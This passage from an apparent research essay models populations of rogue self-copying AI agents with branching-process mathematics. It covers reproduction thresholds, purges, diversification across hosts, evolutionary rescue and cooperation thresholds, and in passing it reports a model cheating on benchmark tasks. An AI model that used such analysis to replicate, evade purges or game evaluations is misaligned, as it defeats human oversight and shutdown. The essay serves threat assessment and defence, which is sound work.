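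Human minutes may also be the wrong unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI agents barely increases as tasks go from two to 30 human minutes, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. A constant hazard per human minute would not produce that plateau.

How an agent's hazard changes with age can determine whether its R is above or below one. If an instance's copying time equals its half-life, R is exactly one under a constant hazard. If its lifetime followed a Weibull curve with the same median and a k of 0.6, R would be about 2.4. Half of the instances would still die before making a copy, but a few would last a very long time and make many. With the same median and a k of 2, R would be about 0.56. Nobody has measured k for the lifetimes of self-copying agents, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match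 the value for benchmark tasks.

### Why a failed task is not a death

Time horizons have grown much longer since Ord's first paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If copying would take a human expert six hours, using 12 hours as the half-life would give an R of 2.4. The two ends of the interval would give 0.84 and 15, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the population would grow.

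The figures for later models are less certain still. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human that long. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were becoming harder to measure. Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal work. At an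 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The main problem, which even a perfect measurement wouldn't solve, is that an agent can fail a task without dying. An agent fails one of METR's tasks if it submits bad work or reaches the limit on time or text. Neither would stop it from trying again. Putting a time horizon into the half-life formula treats every failure as fatal, which makes the agent look more fragile than it is.

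In other respects, a horizon measured on benchmarks makes the agent look sturdier, because nobody in a benchmark is trying to find the agent and switch it off, and it doesn't have to earn money to pay for its server. Ord lists lax resource constraints and the absence of other agents among the ways METR's tasks may differ from the real world. An agent with a very long horizon could complete every job it attempted and still lose its server within days because the hosting company noticed it had paid with a stolen card.

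Task time also differs from calendar time. METR states that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but a monthly hosting bill is due every month however fast the agent works. To use the half-life formula, one would need both T and h in ordinary days.

Benchmarks could help researchers estimate a, the chance that an attempt at copying succeeds, if the tasks resembled copying closely enough. They provide almost no information about f, the chance that an attempt kills the agent. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts has an R of 50 if one attempt in 100 kills it, but an R of 1 if every failure does. To estimate f, researchers would have to leave agents running after they fail and record what eventually stops them.

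### Doomed populations that last for months

A population with R below one will certainly die out, but it may take a long time. Suppose 1,000 instances each have a birth rate of 0.09 per day and a death rate of 0.10 per day. R is then 0.9, and the expected population shrinks by about 1% a day. About 370 instances should remain after 100 days and 26 after a year.

When will the last one die? The chance that a single founder still has living descendants after t days is

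(d − b)E / (d − bE), where E = e^(−(d − b)t)

The population dies out when all 1,000 lineages have ended. The chance that this has happened reaches one-half around day 500, when the formula gives each lineage about a 0.0007 chance of still surviving. In nine cases out of ten, the last instance dies between day 354 and day 758. Instances live ten days on average, and the population makes about 9,000 copies before it dies out.

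The starting size matters less than how far R is below one. A population that started with ten times as many instances would last only about 230 days longer. If the birth rate were 0.05 instead of 0.09, the median time to extinction would fall to about 130 days. With no copying at all, the last of the 1,000 instances would still take about 73 days to fail.

A population's survival for several months is therefore weak evidence that it can sustain itself. Growth is also weak evidence if people notice only the lineages that last. Of the 1,000 founders above, about 945 would have no living descendants after 100 days, and their lineages would have left nothing to find. The other 55 lineages would have almost seven members each on average. An investigator who found one of these and traced it back to a single agent three months earlier would probably conclude that it was multiplying.

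Even real growth may not last, because the rates can change. In one of Kendall's examples, drawn from work on cosmic-ray showers, the birth rate stays fixed while the death rate rises in proportion to elapsed time, and extinction is certain. Suppose agents have a birth rate of 0.1 per day, and their death rate starts at zero and rises by 0.001 every day as defenders improve. The expected number of descendants of one founder climbs to about 148 on day 100, falls back to one by day 200 and then approaches zero. For the first three months, measurements would correctly show R above one, even though the population would eventually die out.

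Counting births and deaths is the more reliable way to estimate R. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the birth-and-death process* (Keiding, 1974) covers how to estimate the two rates when a population is observed continuously for a fixed period. The best estimate of the birth rate is the number of births divided by the total time that all the instances spent alive, and the best estimate of the death rate is the number of deaths divided by the same total. The total time cancels out of the ratio, so the estimate of R is births divided by deaths. Near the threshold, a confident estimate requires many births and deaths. With 90 births and 100 deaths, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% range runs from about 0.68 to 1.2. Distinguishing an R of 0.9 from an R of 1 would take roughly 700 births and slightly more deaths.

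## Failures that many copies share

The calculations so far assume that instances fail independently, so they leave out common shocks, which are single events that kill or disable many instances together. An estimate of R from births and deaths also treats every death as separate evidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 deaths happened on one afternoon, when a hosting company closed an account. Those 60 deaths reflect a single decision, and nobody could tell from them how often such decisions occur.

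Copies of one agent can fail together because they have so much in common. They run the same weights or call the same hosted model, follow the same instructions and use the same framework. They may also rent from the same host and use the same payment method. An input that crashes one copy may well crash them all. A parent that divides its money among 100 copies protects its lineage against a thief who empties one wallet, unless the same trick works on the other 99.

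Some shocks shut down instances, and others only slow their copying. If a company bans an account, the instances that depend on it stop running at once. If a software maker patches the flaw that let agents reach new machines, the existing instances keep running but make fewer copies. Either event can push R below one for a while.

### Good periods and bad periods

In a branching process in a random environment, conditions vary randomly from one period to the next and change the offspring distribution of every instance at once. Under those shared conditions, each instance leaves copies independently of the others. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved that survival depends on the average of the logarithm of R over time. If that average is zero or negative, extinction is certain. If it is positive, the population has some chance of lasting forever,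 provided that periods in which an instance is almost certain to leave no copies are rare enough.

Logarithms are useful here because growth multiplies. After three periods, the expected size of a lineage is the product of the three values of R, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Over a long history, the sum is roughly the number of periods times the average log R. If that average is negative, the product shrinks towards zero, and so does the chance that the lineage is still alive, since that chance can't exceed the product.

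Suppose, for illustration, that R is 3 in half of all periods and 0.2 in the other half, in random order. One good period and one bad period together multiply the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The equivalent growth factor per period is the geometric mean, the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. Because this is below 1, the population is certain to die out, even though the arithmetic mean of R is 1.6.

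The arithmetic mean still gives the correct expected size, but it is misleading because a few very lucky histories make that size so large. If 1,000 founders face 28 such periods, the expected population at the end is over 500 million, even though a history with 14 good periods and 14 bad ones would leave fewer than one instance on average. About a sixth of the expected population comes from the one history in which all 28 periods are good, which has a one in 268 million chance of happening.

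Smith and Wilkinson assumed that each period's conditions are independent of the last. Real conditions would probably come in runs, since a company that has just found rogue agents on its servers will keep looking for more. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, extended the theory to such runs, as long as the environment's long-run statistics stay the same. de Lima and Machado (2026), in *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations*, restate the criterion, which still depends on the sign of the average log R.

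They also point out that extinction can be certain even when the average chance of surviving a catastrophe is arbitrarily close to 100%. Rare but thorough purges can have this effect. Suppose R is 1.5 in ordinary periods, and that in one period out of 20, on average, a purge leaves only one instance in 1,000. The geometric mean is about 1.06, so the population can last. If the purge leaves one in 10,000 instead, the geometric mean falls to about 0.95 and the population is certain to die out. In both cases, an average of 95% of instances survive each period.

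### Shocks that spare some instances

Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, add common shocks to the birth-death process. Disasters strike at random moments, at an average rate of κ per day, and each living instance survives a disaster with probability p. The population has a chance of lasting only if

b − d > κ ln(1/p)

The left side is the growth rate between disasters. Each disaster multiplies the population by about p, which lowers the logarithm of its size by ln(1/p), and there are κ disasters a day.

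The earlier population, with a birth rate of 0.2 per day and a death rate of 0.1, doubles every week. If disasters come once a month on average, the threshold value of p is just under 5%, so defenders would have to destroy more than 95% of the instances in a typical purge to make extinction certain. For a population with an R of 1.1 and the same death rate, destroying 26% would be enough.

A monthly purge of 96% kills an average of 3.2% of instances per day. If those deaths happened independently, they would raise the death rate from 0.1 to 0.132. R would then be about 1.5, and a founder's lineage would have a 34% chance of lasting. Because each purge hits the whole population at once, extinction is certain instead. The expected population still doubles about every ten days, again because rare histories, here those with unusually few purges, raise the average.

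Extra founders also help less when shocks hit all lineages at once. Suppose each monthly purge kills 90% of the copies, which this population can survive. One founder's lineage then has about a 12% chance of lasting, down from 50% without purges. If the fates of ten founders' lineages were independent, the chance that at least one lasted would be 71%. With shared purges, Hermann and Pfaffelhuber's formula gives 39%, because a badly timed purge tends to eliminate all ten lineages while they are small.

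Anyone who studied this population for two weeks between purges would measure an R of 2 and see no sign of the purges. To estimate its chance of survival, they would need to observe several purges, which might take a year.

### Shocks that spare nobody

Hermann and Pfaffelhuber prove that if p is zero, so that a disaster kills every instance, extinction is certain no matter how high the birth rate is. If such a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance of getting through two years without one is 0.95 to the power 24, or about 29%. A population's chance of surviving two years is therefore at most 29%, whether it has ten members or ten million, and its chance of surviving five years is below 5%.

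How realistic a total catastrophe is depends on what the instances need to run. If they all rely on one hosted model, the company behind it could cause one. If each agent runs its own copy of the weights on scattered hardware, it is harder to think of a single event that would reach them all, though a fault in shared software that appears on a particular date might. An outage that only pauses instances is not a total catastrophe, and neither is a purge that misses a saved version.

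### Groups that can replace each other

Two groups can be much more likely to survive than one if they depend on different companies and a single event rarely hits both. Suppose each group independently has a 5% chance of total loss each month. If they have no contact, the chance that at least one is still running after two years is about 50%. If the survivor always restores the lost group before the next month, the population ends only when both groups are lost in the same month, which has a 0.25% chance of happening in any given month. The population's chance of lasting two years then rises to 94%.

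Any dependency the groups still share limits the population's chance of survival. If there is also a 1% monthly chance of an event that destroys both groups, the 94% chance of survival falls to 74%. Adding more groups could not raise it above 79%, because they would all be exposed to the same event.

Reseeding can even keep groups alive that would each die out on their own. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (Evans, Ralph and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier result for populations that mix fully between places in each generation. Their growth factor is the geometric mean over time of the arithmetic average across places. For two groups whose R is 3 or 0.2, independently and with equal probability, this gives a growth factor of about 1.11, compared with 0.77 for either group alone.

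For example, two groups might start with 100 instances each. In one period the first group has an R of 3 and the second has an R of 0.2, and in the next period they swap. If no instances move between the groups, the groups go to 300 and 20, then both to 60, so the total falls from 200 to 120. If the instances spread out evenly after the first period, each group has 160 members when the conditions swap, and the total reaches 512. Movement helps because it takes instances out of the group that has just done well, before conditions there change, and puts them in the group that may do well next.

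With three groups, the growth factor is 1.29, and with ten it is 1.53, close to the arithmetic mean of 1.6. But these figures assume that conditions vary independently between groups. If two groups share the same conditions in more than about 30% of periods, their growth factor falls below one again. If all groups always share the same conditions, the growth factor is 0.77 however many groups there are.

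Biologists have seen the effect in living populations. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers varied the temperature of separate cultures of *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled pond organism. When the temperatures varied independently, cultures linked by movement always lasted to the end of the experiment, but some of the unlinked cultures died out. The conference abstract *The inflationary effects of environmental fluctuations ensure the persistence of sink meta-populations* reports that linked cultures of the same species lasted for many generations, though none could have lasted alone.

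*Source-Sink Colonization as a Possible Strategy of Insects Living in Temporary Habitats* illustrates how much timing matters, using simulations of habitats that come and go. Insects that could travel far had a close to 100% chance of persisting when habitats changed at random and the insects moved often, but at most about a 10% chance when all the habitats changed together. For insects that travelled only short distances, the maximums were about 50% and zero.

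### What diversity costs

Separate groups help only if members can move between them with little loss and the alternatives are nearly as good as the original. In the two-group example, losing a little over 10% of the population in each period's moves would reduce the growth factor to one. Evans and colleagues mention a woody weed, *Mimosa pigra*, that doubled every 1.2 years in favourable Australian wetlands but only every 6.7 years across the region, because its seeds had to cross unsuitable savanna to reach the next wetland.

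The second group may also be worse at copying. An agent that works well with one model may work poorly with another, and its instructions may not suit a different framework. If R in the second group is always a third lower than in the first (2 or 0.13 instead of 3 or 0.2), splitting the population evenly between the groups gives a growth factor of about 0.92, so the population dies out despite its diversity.

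De Lima and Machado analyse a case in which every group eventually suffers a catastrophe and its survivors scatter to start new groups. If a group has ten members on average when the catastrophe comes, and each has a 15% chance of surviving, the group leaves an average of 1.5 survivors. If every survivor founds its own group, the number of groups tends to grow. But if the survivors choose at random between two destinations, each with room for one new group, they found only about 0.9 new groups on average, because some survivors pick the same place.

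A lineage can become more varied by accident, as when Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights instead of its own. This protects the lineage against a problem with either model, but not against a problem with something both generations share, such as a harness or a type of vulnerable server.

### Flaws that every copy inherits

Copies can share a failure without any outside event. If a mistake in a founder's instructions always causes it to lose its server, copies with the same instructions will lose theirs too. On many of METR's tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. This suggests that such failures often depend on the model and the task rather than on chance, so more copies of the model would not amount to independent attempts.

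Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having a flaw that dooms all its lineages. Without the flaw, it behaves like case B, in which a founder's lineage has a two-thirds chance of lasting, so a single founder's overall chance is 33%. If fifty founders are copied from this one agent, there is a 50% chance that at least one lineage lasts, and more copies would not raise that chance. Fifty founders built separately by different people, each with its own 50% chance of a flaw, would almost certainly include one whose lineage lasts. The earlier result for independent founders applies only to this second group.

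Repeated failure is good evidence of an inherited flaw only if an agent without the flaw would usually succeed. If the first three lineages of the copied agent die out, the chance that the agent is free of the flaw drops from 50% to under 4%. If a sound version of the agent resembled case A instead, where most lineages die out anyway, even ten failures would lower that chance only to about 35%.

Flaws can also build up over generations. De Lima and Machado model cumulative damage as a fall in a colony's growth rate by the same proportion in every generation. In their model, extinction is certain if each member has any fixed chance of dying in a catastrophe, however small. Files don't wear out as bodies do, and software can check that a copy matches the original exactly. Cumulative damage is more likely to come from an agent editing its own instructions before passing them on.

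### When a doomed lineage changes in time

Edits can also save a shrinking population if they produce a heritable variant that can grow, and the variant gets established before the population is gone. This is called evolutionary rescue, and epidemiologists have studied it in diseases that jump from animals to people but don't yet spread well between people. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia and colleagues, 2003) showed that raising a pathogen's reproduction number can greatly increase the chance of an epidemic, even if the increase leaves the number below one. Longer chains of infection give the pathogen more opportunities to evolve a number above one.

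With an R of 0.9, a founder's lineage makes nine new copies on average before it dies out. Suppose that one new copy in 1,000 is a supercritical variant and that 30% of such variants found lasting lineages, as they would in the birth-death process with an R of about 1.43. The chance of rescue is then about 9 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.27%, per founder. That is negligible for one escaped agent, but with 1,000 founders, the chance that at least one lineage is rescued is about 93%.

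The result is sensitive to each of the chosen numbers. At an R of 0.5, a founder leads to one new copy on average instead of nine, and the chance of rescue for 1,000 founders drops to 26%. Lowering R further below one is therefore worthwhile even when the original type is already certain to die out. If rescue needs two separate changes, each with a one in 1,000 chance, and the first has no benefit alone, the chance of rescue at R = 0.9 is only about 2%.

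*Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* simulates this process in an epidemic. The original strain has a reproduction number of only 0.25, and infections fall almost to zero. Once the pathogen's average fitness rises above four times its starting value, the reproduction number exceeds one and infections rise again. The simulation used a mutation rate 100 times higher than the paper's scenario of an ordinary pandemic, so although it shows that rescue from a reproduction number far below one is possible, it doesn't show that such rescue is common.

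A purge can prevent rescue or help it. If a purge kills 900 of the 1,000 founders at random before they make any copies, the chance of rescue falls from 93% to 24%. But if the variants are the only agents the purge can't reach, only they survive it. If defenders then stop because so few agents remain, they leave behind the ones that are hardest to remove.

### Whether selection would produce better spreaders

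Some writers on OpenClaw-like agents expect selection to make this worse over time. Agents that are better at surviving and copying themselves, or more inclined to try, leave more copies, and those copies inherit the files that produced these traits. Variation would come from changes to instructions and history logs. These changes need not be random, because an agent could work out which ones would help it operate better and start a copy with them.

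If the differences are heritable, selection can be quick. If 1% of a population has an R of 1.1 and the rest have an R of 0.9, the better type makes up half of the population after about 23 generations. With values of 1.01 and 0.99, the same shift takes about 230 generations, and the hosts, models and defences would probably all have changed by then.

Deliberate redesign doesn't guarantee improvement, however. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors as a tree that branches endlessly and never returns to an earlier program. Each program has a fixed fitness, which is the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants. Harris proves that average fitness need not rise and can fall towards zero. The simplest example is a chain in which every program designs a slightly worse successor.

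A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do rather than on its own fitness. Harris measures this by averaging the fitness of the descendants in each generation and then taking the geometric mean of those averages over time. A mediocre program can therefore displace an excellent one if it designs better successors.

Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies. Locked copies preserve each improvement, so a bad redesign can't undo it. Lines of locked copies with fitness near the maximum then outgrow everything else. Without the upper limit, a large share of the population can repeatedly have zero fitness, even with locking.

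These results apply only loosely to rogue replication. In Harris's model, people control the computing power and decide which programs get more of it. Without human control, the closest equivalent of fitness would be R. The model also tracks each program's share of the population, so a lineage can "take over" a population that is shrinking towards extinction. Programs in the model can't communicate, cooperate or borrow code from each other. Their fitness also never changes, so the model can't represent a patch that suddenly halves the R of the most successful variant.

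Harris also reviews the survival of the flattest, a result from biology that could apply to agents that edit themselves. A type that reproduces very well but can't tolerate changes may lose to a slower type that can, and experiments on viruses have confirmed this. In an illustrative case with two traits, a type with an R of 2 whose typical mutation is as large as its range of tolerance has a growth factor of only 0.76, while a type with an R of 1.2 and ten times that tolerance has one of about 1.09. Selection among agents that often rewrite their instructions might therefore favour robust instructions over the ones that copy fastest.

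The main objection to the argument is that copied agents might not differ in any heritable way that affects their survival. If the copies are exact, selection has no differences to act on. Many edits would change an agent's tone or notes without affecting its chances of survival, and an agent may spread widely because it landed by luck on a good server, which its copies don't inherit. Agents that rely on a hosted model get most of their ability from that model, so when the company upgrades it, they all improve at once, whatever their ancestry.

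The objection is strong for accidental changes but weaker for deliberate ones. An agent's files can include its choice of model, its working methods and lessons from earlier failures, all of which could plausibly affect how many copies it makes. Researchers could test this by starting copies of successful and unsuccessful agents on similar machines and comparing how many viable copies each group makes. If the two groups did equally well, the parents' success was probably luck, and selection would have little effect.

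Where selection works, it tends to make the population more uniform, because the descendants of one successful variant replace the others. That raises R in the conditions that favoured the variant, but it also makes more of the population depend on the same model, host or method. A single patch or ban could then remove most of the population.

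## How cooperation and crowding change the threshold

In the models so far, an instance's chances of copying itself don't depend on how many others exist, so R is the same for ten instances as for ten thousand. Cooperation could make R rise as a population grows, while competition for machines would eventually make it fall.

Ecologists call the first pattern an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Under a strong Allee effect, a population grows above a critical size and shrinks below it. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. Crawley and Tanaka use an ecological model to ask whether AI agents that cooperate could have a critical population size.

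### Growth with and without cooperation

Their model runs in rounds, each lasting as long as one attempt to add members. In each round, the population loses a fraction L of its members. A successful attempt adds A new members, on average, for each existing one. (Crawley and Tanaka write μ for L and κ for A.)

Suppose first that the agents work alone, and that each one's attempt succeeds with probability S. The expected change in a population of N members is then

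N(A × S − L) per round

The population grows if S is greater than L/A. This is the same as the usual threshold, R > 1, because R here is A × S/L. There is no critical population size, because doubling N doubles both the gains and the losses.

If the agents cooperate, all N work on a single attempt each round, which succeeds with probability S(N). The expected change becomes N[A × S(N) − L]. The probability of success must still exceed L/A, but a group may now pass that threshold by growing, even if no agent improves.

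### Why larger groups might succeed more often

Crawley and Tanaka treat adding a member as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Opportunities differ in how many correct steps they require, so a group that can search more deeply succeeds more often. They assume that each extra level of depth resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures and multiplies the number of paths, and therefore the work, by the same factor.

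Together, these assumptions mean that the chance of failure falls by a fixed proportion each time the work doubles. If each level doubles the paths and resolves 2.4% of the remaining failures, for instance, then twice the work buys one more level and cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%. Finally, they assume that useful work is proportional to the number of agents, which requires the agents to search mostly different branches and share what they find. The result is

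S(N) = 1 − (1 − S₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

Here N₀ is the size of a group that someone has tested, S₀ is that group's chance of success, and g is the collaboration gain, which Crawley and Tanaka write as β. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−g). Setting S(N) equal to L/A and solving for N gives

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − S₀)/(1 − L/A)]^(1/g)

There is no critical size if L is as large as A, because even a group that always succeeded couldn't replace its losses.

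In one example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. A group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold is 20%, and the gain is 0.035. R is therefore 0.5 at the largest size tested, and the population shrinks. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463, so a population of 500 of the same agents would be expected to grow.

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups cannot show that large ones are safe. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, while measuring how success changes. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier-Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow, but had published results for security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

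### How firm the critical size is

The figure of 463 is very sensitive to the inputs because, with a gain of 0.035, the exponent 1/g is about 29. If the laboratory estimated the 10% success rate from ten successes in 100 trials, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 5.5% to 17%. The critical size would be about 1,900 at the low end of that range and about 40 at the high end.

The model also assumes that a successful attempt adds members in proportion to the size of the group. This is reasonable if a success gives every agent a way to start copies, but less so if it yields a fixed number of machines. If L is 0.1 and each success adds 100 members regardless of group size, then with the same S(N) the population would be expected to grow when it had fewer than about 170 members and shrink when it had more. Cooperation would still make success more likely, but the population would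 have a limit on its growth and no critical size that it had to reach first.

### Evidence on larger groups

The largest experiment that Crawley and Tanaka cite is in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, without internet access or a central manager. A single agent's version of pandoc, a document converter, passed 34% of the tests. The share rose to 51% with 128 agents and 55% with 1,024. Across five programs, the average share rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128.

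If we treat failed tests like failed attempts, these results imply a gain of about 0.056 for pandoc and 0.026 for the five programs together. But an agent that completes 55% of the steps needed to copy itself has made no copy, so it is not a partial success like a program that passes 55% of its tests. Crawley and Tanaka say that such results motivate the shape of their curve but do not measure the chance of adding members to a population.

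They also fitted the curve to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with one, four and 16 agents, at five levels of reasoning effort. The gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a software-security benchmark and between 0.113 and 0.328 on difficult web searches. In their example, the critical size would be about 1,800 with a gain of 0.025 and about 90 with a gain of 0.069. They treat the fits only as a consistency check, because many other curves would pass close to the three points but give quite different results for 1,000 agents.

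On the web searches, the gain was largest at the lowest level of effort and smallest at the highest, but the security results showed no such pattern. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from collective rewards, mentions a finding similar to the web search result, that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. Better models might therefore have a higher S₀ but a lower g, so the critical size could move either way.

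*Avalon-M1* also reports that Claude Opus 5.5's scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising as teams grew from one agent to 100, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This pattern is consistent with the model, in which each doubling removes fewer failures than the last. A ceiling on performance would be a bigger problem, because the group might never reach the threshold.

Some experiments have found limits to how much adding agents helps. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) paired a lead agent with two to 16 workers. When the workers helped with planning, the gain over a single agent rose from 3.2% with two workers to 7.1% with 16. Workers that wrote or checked code stopped helping once there were four of them.

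A likely cause is that copies of one model tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. If every pair of agents has correlation c, a team of N is equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)c] independent agents, a number that can never exceed 1/c. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated their answers produced no more variety than one. On arithmetic problems, 30 agents were equivalent to about two if they debated and about six if they only rechecked their own work. Among the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit.

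In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a correlation of 0.05 would limit any group to the work of 20 independent agents. Its chance of success would never exceed about 12%, so no group could be large enough to grow. A critical size would exist only if the correlation were below about 0.002. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used small models, and their agents all answered the same question. The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested claimed separate pieces of work, which should reduce duplication.

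In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka vary how useful work scales with population size, N. If work grows as N^0.72 instead of N, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If work levels off at around 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550, but a gain below 0.026 would rule out growth at any size. If agents interfere with each other enough that total work falls beyond 1,500 agents, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 members. *MECoBench* (2026) found congestion at a much smaller scale. In simulated physical environments with a fixed budget of steps, performance generally rose and then fell as teams grew from one agent to five.

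### When everyone shares one attempt

Crawley and Tanaka's equation tracks the expected size of the population. But because all members share one attempt each round, its outcome affects them all, and typical growth can be much lower than expected growth.

Take A = 0.5 and L = 0.1, which give the 20% threshold in their example. These two values are illustrative, since the paper specifies only their ratio. A successful round multiplies the population by 1.4 (0.5 gained and 0.1 lost), and a failed round multiplies it by 0.9. As with the good and bad periods considered earlier, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, so the typical population grows only if

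S × ln(1.4) + (1 − S) × ln(0.9) > 0

This requires a success probability of about 0.238 instead of 0.20, which raises the critical size from 463 to about 1,900. At sizes between those two, the expected population grows but a typical population shrinks.

| Members at the start | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Approximate chance of lasting growth |
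|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% | −3.6% | under 1% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 | −1.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% | −0.8% | 25% |
| 1,900 | 23.8% | +1.9% | 0 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% | +1.9% | 90% |

Neither critical size is a sharp boundary. In *Pushed beyond the brink*, Roth and Schreiber (2014) studied populations whose growth improves with size and whose members all experience the same random conditions. They proved that if such a population typically shrinks when small and grows when large, it will almost certainly die out if it starts small enough and almost certainly grow if it starts large enough, but either can happen in between. In their simulations, larger random swings helped populations that started small, because a run of good conditions could lift them over the threshold.

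The gap between expected and typical growth depends on how much each attempt changes the population. If A and L were both ten times smaller, the threshold for expected growth would still be 20%, but the critical size for typical growth would be only about 530. Splitting a population of 1,000 into ten separate teams would also make it depend less on any one attempt, but each team of 100 would succeed only 15.6% of the time, so the population would shrink.

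### Lone founders and newcomers

A single founder is very unlikely to establish a population if growth depends on cooperation. Extending the same curve to one agent gives a success probability of 0.8% and an R of about 0.04. *Immigration-extinction dynamics of stochastic populations* (2013) likewise finds that a strong Allee effect greatly reduces a single newcomer's chance of establishing a population.

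A steady supply of newcomers can make up for this. In *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population* (2015), a small population with occasional arrivals stays below its critical size for a long time, until a rare fluctuation pushes it above that size and it grows almost without interruption. The earlier population with an R of 0.9 and 20 new founders per generation averaged 200 members. If copies and founders arrive at random, its size would typically vary by about 30 in either direction. A critical size of 250 would therefore be easy to reach, but one of 463 would not. This assumes that founders can find one another and work together, which agents that escaped from different companies might be unable to do.

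### If larger populations are easier to detect

Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate, L, constant, but even a modest rise in L as the population grows would make a large difference. Suppose A is 0.5 and L starts at 10% per round, rising by one percentage point for every 1,000 members. The expected population then grows only when it has between about 870 and 2,000 members. If L rises twice as fast, the expected population doesn't grow at any size. Even with the slower rise, the typical population shrinks at every size, because luck in each attempt still affects all the members together.

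The loss rate could also fall as the population grows. Roth and Schreiber cite a field study of oak trees in which insects and other invertebrates destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops but as little as 30% in large ones, because a large crop gave the limited number of seed-eaters more than they could eat. Human investigators might also be able to remove only a limited number of instances. Suppose they can remove 20 a day from the earlier population, which has a birth rate of 0.2 per day and a death rate of 0.1. Without them, a population of N members would grow by 0.1 × N per day, so with them it shrinks if it has fewer than 200 members and grows if it has more. The population therefore has a critical size even though its members never cooperate.

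Which effect would dominate probably depends on how defenders work. A company that automatically checks every account can remove any number of instances, and a larger population gives it more chances to learn what to look for. But if a person has to investigate each machine, defenders could fall behind as the population grows.

### When machines run out

When machines are limited, the population has a carrying capacity, the size at which births and deaths balance. The population grows when it is below this size and shrinks when it is above it.

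One simple model has H suitable machines, each with room for one instance. Instances try to copy themselves onto machines chosen at random, and an attempt fails if the machine is occupied. When n machines are occupied, each instance has a birth rate of b(1 − n/H) and a constant death rate of d. If R = b/d is the ratio of these rates for the first few instances, the carrying capacity is H(1 − 1/R). With R = 2, the population levels off when it occupies half of the machines.

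At that point each instance makes one viable copy on average, so R measured then would be one. The population is much more robust than this suggests. If a purge removed 90% of the instances, 95% of the machines would be free and R would rise to 1.9. Permanently securing half of the machines would be more effective. Since instances choose machines at random, half of their otherwise successful attempts would fail, and R would fall to one even with every remaining machine free.

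Extinction is nevertheless certain in the long run. Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, prove this under two main conditions. The population must not tend to grow once it reaches some size K, and the probability that the next change is a single death must never fall below some fixed positive value ε. The first condition ensures that the population keeps returning below K. Each time it does, there is a chance of at least ε^(K−1) that all its members die one after another before it recovers. Because this minimum is fixed, however small it is, one of these returns must eventually end in extinction. Watson and Galton's conclusion that every surname disappears would have been right for a population with this kind of limit.

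### How long extinction takes

The wait can be extremely long. For the model with H machines, Assaf and Meerson (2009), in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations*, derive the average time until an established population dies out. When H is large, it is approximately

(1/d) × [R/(R − 1)²] × √(2π/H) × e^(H(ln R − 1 + 1/R))

The last factor matters most. At R = 2, it is about 48 for 20 machines and about 245 million for 100. With the other factors included, the average wait is about 53 instance lifetimes for 20 machines and 120 million for 100. If instances live for ten days on average, that is about a year and a half for 20 machines and more than three million years for 100.

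A population with a low R tends to die out much sooner than one of the same size with a higher R. With 1,000 machines and an R of 1.1, the population levels off at about 91 members and lasts about 19 years on average. With 182 machines and an R of 2, it also levels off at 91, but the formula gives a survival time of hundreds of trillions of instance lifetimes.

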